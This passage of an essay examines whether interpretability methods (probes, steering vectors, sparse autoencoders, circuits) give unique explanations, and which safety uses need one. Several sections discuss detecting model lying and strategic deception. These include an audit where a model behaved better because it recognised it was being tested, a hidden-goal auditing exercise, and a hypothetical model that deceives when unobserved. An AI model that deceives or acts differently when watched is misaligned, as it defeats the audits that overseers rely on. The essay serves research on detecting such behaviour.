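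Even a single model may have more than one circuit for the same prediction. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 16 short story prompts. Circuits of 20 neurons gave the right token at least 95% of its original probability for 14 prompts, but removing the circuit reduced that probability to a fifth or less for only 11. For some prompts, a small circuit was enough to make the prediction, but the model could still largely make it without that circuit, which suggests it had other routes to the same answer.

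Concept bottlenecks should encode named concepts more consistently across training runs, because every run learns from the same labels, but nothing similar constrains what the unnamed channel encodes. Researchers could test the consistency of weight-sparse models by training several with different seeds, matching their channels by what they respond to, and checking whether circuits such as the one for closing strings reappear. The existing models are small enough to make this practical.

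## Which uses of interpretability need a unique answer

Extra assumptions, evidence from the weights and constraints on training all reduce the number of ways to describe a network, but none of them has yet reduced it to one. Méloux and colleagues, who counted the many explanations of a tiny XOR network, suggest that predicting or controlling a network may not require a unique explanation, but that understanding it does. However, prediction and control include quite different tasks, and having several explanations is a much bigger problem for some of them than for others.

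### Detecting a known concept

To detect when a model is lying, developers with labelled examples can train a probe and measure how often it is right. It doesn't matter whether other directions would work equally well. Barez and colleagues suggest considering supervised methods such as probes, which may be more reliable than SAEs, when researchers already know which concept they want. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, supports this suggestion. It reports that the team had expected probes built from a few SAE latents to hold up better on unfamiliar data, and that this was mostly false.

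Having several probes that score equally well is a problem when they disagree on cases missing from the test data. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 when the model is lying, and the second is 1 when it is explicitly planning to lie. If the two always occur together in the labelled examples, probes along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give identical scores. If the model later lies without an explicit plan, the activation is (1, 0), and the probes give 1, 0 and 0.5. Google DeepMind warns of this kind of failure, in which a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions does very well on a benchmark but misses strategic deception.

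The developers don't need to find a single correct direction for lying, but they do need examples that distinguish the candidate directions. If they have none, they can train several probes and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

### Steering behaviour

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) explains why many vectors can steer a model equally well. Adding a small multiple α of a vector *v* to an activation changes the output scores by roughly α*Jv*, where *J* is the Jacobian from that layer to the output. If another vector *v*₀ satisfies *Jv*₀ = 0, then *v* + *v*₀ steers the model just as *v* does. For example, if only the first of two numbers affects the output, (1, 0) and (1, 3) have the same effect, although they point about 72 degrees apart. In a real model, the effects match only approximately, and the Jacobian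 varies between prompts, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another.

The experiments covered five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 3 billion. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the measured trait by only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Another test compared the usual steering vector, a difference of averages, with the direction along which the activations varied most. The two vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but their effects never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

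The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. A direction of greatest variation has no natural sign, so the procedure could just as easily have returned the opposite vector, which ought to steer the other way. When two vectors that point partly in opposite directions give the same result, a likely explanation is that neither did much. Still, the basic point is sound, and it undermines the claim that a successful steering vector must be the model's own representation of a trait, though it doesn't make the vector less useful for steering.

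Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release is a good example. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

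In this case, however, the researchers used steering to make a measurement. Google DeepMind points out that it is hard to show that such an intervention caused the bad behaviour by removing the awareness and not through a side effect. Two vectors might suppress the awareness equally well but have different side effects, so one might give a 5% rate of bad behaviour and the other 12%. Any vector that works is good enough for controlling a model, but a measurement is trustworthy only if different reasonable vectors give similar results.

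### Searching for unknown dangerous concepts

Developers can't train a probe for a danger they haven't thought of. To practise finding such dangers, Marks and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams who didn't know the goal to discover it. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs, and considers them a powerful tool for discovery, though it no longer prioritises them.

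A search of this kind can succeed without a unique dictionary. A suspicious latent is a lead that the team can follow up by testing the model's behaviour. If another SAE splits the same concept into three latents, any of the three might lead to the same discovery. The danger is that a team trains only one SAE and it has no latent for the concept.

Training more SAEs helps, but slowly. If a latent appears in only 5% of training runs, ten independent runs have a 40% chance of finding it, and it takes 45 runs to reach 90%. Extra runs also don't fix problems that every run shares, such as absorption.

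Nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare an SAE with, but researchers can check whether SAEs from different runs agree. Nelson and colleagues call this agreement a "bare minimum", and it is a reasonable standard for anyone who claims to know which concepts a network uses. It is too strict for a search, because a team that kept only the latents shared by all its SAEs would discard many of the rare ones, which may include the one it needs.

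### Certifying that nothing important was missed

The hardest case is a search that finds nothing. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that finds no deception circuit and concludes that the model is safe, although the team had analysed only 30% of the model's computation. They also describe a team that inspects the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious behaviour. This team could miss a latent that contributes to deception because its description is harmless.

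Another limitation is that many of these searches examine a substitute for the network. Barez and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment that replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with the output of a cross-layer transcoder. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The original could therefore contain a deception mechanism even if a substitute like this does not.

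Non-uniqueness would be a problem even with a perfect reconstruction. Suppose a model deceives people when it is unobserved and honesty would put it at a disadvantage. One dictionary might have a single latent for this combination, which an inspector would flag immediately. Another might have separate latents for "nobody is watching" and "honesty is disadvantageous", which a later layer combines. Both dictionaries are accurate, but an inspector who read only the latent descriptions would pass the model if they used the second dictionary.

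A certificate therefore has to rest on a property that is the same in every acceptable description, or on a description that there is good reason to prefer. The description must also be complete, because even a unique one can leave things out.

Partial coverage may be enough for less demanding purposes. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. That would cover about 81% of the times the model uses a concept. This would be very valuable as one safeguard among several, but it wouldn't be enough to certify a model as safe, especially if the missing concepts include the dangerous ones.

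### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers disagree about whether to pursue the kind of understanding that certification would need. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely stopped pursuing it. The team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs, which it judged by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. It now thinks it would have learned much faster by testing them on practical tasks. It recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety, finding a task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal, and trying the simplest methods first. Under this approach, non-uniqueness matters only if it makes a method fail.

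The approach works well when the substitute task resembles the eventual use. But several explanations can pass the same test and make different predictions elsewhere, so success on the substitute task may not carry over. The team recognises the general risk and advises researchers to keep looking for ways an explanation could succeed on the substitute task but fail in real use.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the larger goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), writing for himself rather than the company. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once, including ones the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know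 when it will stop working, which matters because future systems will probably look very different from current ones.

Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible, and says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest metrics researchers can think of. One metric Gao proposes checks whether written explanations of features can replace the real activations without making the model worse. Another checks whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Neither tests whether a different explanation would do equally well, so even the ambitious programme could meet its own targets without finding a unique answer.

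In a reply, one commenter objects that answering even a single question about a model with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it, which the commenter thinks is unattainable. The commenter adds that the programme is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one if it aims only for more confidence than simpler methods allow.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that there is a unique answer to look for. They think a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of the computations it performs on the representations it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values, not just its outputs, match the network's activations at each layer. This rules out explanations that produce the right output through different intermediate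 steps. But two dictionaries of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so matching the activations doesn't determine how to divide them into features.

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers shouldn't expect to find compact mechanisms at all. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. They suggest that if such a short explanation were enough, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A summary leaves out the long tail of unusual cases, which is often where the risks are.

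This is a strong argument against summarising a whole model, but a weaker one against explaining a particular behaviour. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing Python strings has 12 nodes, and the size of the model doesn't rule out a circuit that small. But such circuits cover very simple behaviours in small, specially trained models, so they don't refute the argument.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that mechanistic interpretability has produced almost no practical benefit. They recommend working with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can use to make models more honest or to remove dangerous knowledge. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers did something similar. Google DeepMind counts the Sonnet 4.5 result as a success for interpretability researchers but agrees that the work isn't really mechanistic interpretability, so the two sides disagree less about which methods work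 than the titles of their pieces suggest.

### Reporting only what the descriptions share

Researchers can also take a middle position between demanding one answer and accepting any that works, by reporting only what equally good descriptions have in common. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend looking for what stays the same when the training run, task or model size changes. They cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent while the components implementing it changed, and the finding that unstable SAE latents occupy reproducible subspaces.

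For example, suppose one dictionary contains the vectors (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for formal, and another contains (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The dictionaries share no vectors, but they span the same plane. A researcher can safely report that the information about both concepts lies in this plane and that erasing the plane would remove it, but not which direction represents French.

Such a report becomes less informative as the descriptions differ more. The region that GPT-2's unstable latents share takes up so much of the activation space that researchers learn little from knowing a concept lies in it. Researchers also never have all the valid descriptions to compare, so what ten SAEs of the same type have in common may come from the type of SAE. Causal effects are often easier to compare. If five vectors at one layer all make a model write French, a researcher can report that the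 layer influences the choice of language without deciding between the vectors.

### Testing for a shared algorithm

Two networks can also share an algorithm that nobody has identified. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose a way to test for this. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They compare whole families of networks to avoid the problem that a single network can have many interpretations.

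Their method creates variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. It then takes one variant of the first network as a reference and checks which is closer to it, another variant of the same network or a variant of the second. Closeness here means how well a linear map can translate between two variants' activations. The method repeats this comparison many times, including with the networks' roles swapped. If the networks share an algorithm, the variant from the same network should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score falls to 0.5 if that variant is closer 75% of the time, and to 0 if it is always closer.

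Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known algorithms: deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four that sort the list and two that count, built each into a transformer, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program scored 0.01. The scores therefore reflected both the exact program and the general approach.

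They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, where earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits. The average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters matched one with 160 million, which suggests that researchers could study the small model and apply the results to the large one. This would save work, and it doesn't require a unique description of either model.

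The result for language models might instead be due to the architecture and training data that models in the same family share, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. A stronger test would include two models from one family that solve a task differently. The method also depends partly on interpretation, because the researchers used published circuits to decide which components they could safely change.

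Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the answer depends on the chosen level of detail. At the coarsest level, an interpretation covers only whether a network gives the right outputs, so all networks that give them have the same interpretation. At the finest level, every setting of the weights is a separate interpretation. Someone has to choose a level in between, and the right choice depends on what they want to know. For example, two models might count as equivalent on ordinary prompts even though only one has a rare exception that matters for an audit.

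### Whether good practice is enough

Barez and colleagues offer practical advice for working without a unique answer. They recommend describing SAE latents as "one valid approximate decomposition" rather than as the true features, reporting how stable the latents are across seeds, and trying several types of SAE. They also recommend testing whether a latent is necessary for the behaviour, whether it is sufficient, and whether changing it affects anything else. Finally, they advise researchers to report how much of the model the analysis covered and to include behavioural tests alongside it.

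Hu and colleagues point out that decoding a concept from the activations doesn't show that the network uses it, and that changing the output by altering a part doesn't show what that part does. For example, briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The brief silencing had disrupted other circuits, so it was a poor guide to what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly what a part is thought to do, then designing interventions for which rival accounts predict different results.

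Following this advice would have caught some of the errors described earlier. Geiger and colleagues' language model seemed to store whether one word implies another, but a more specific test showed that it had stored the two words separately. Drori's pruned circuit followed a nonsense rule, but checking the full model would show that it doesn't.

These checks would miss other errors. Absorption happens with every seed, so a latent that misses some cases can still look stable. If the misses are rare, it will also do well on tests of necessity. In the XOR network, two different algorithms passed every intervention. Barez and colleagues say that several explanations can remain consistent with all the evidence, even after extensive work, and leave open whether researchers should expect a single explanation.

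The advice helps least with certification. Barez and colleagues would have researchers say that they found no deception circuit among, for example, the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, rather than claim that the model has none. This is more honest, but it's hard to know how reassuring it should be, because the size of the examined share depends on how one divides the model into components, and 10% of the components could account for most of the relevant computation or hardly any of it. A developer deciding whether to release the model would know where the researchers had looked, but not how likely they were to have looked in the right place.
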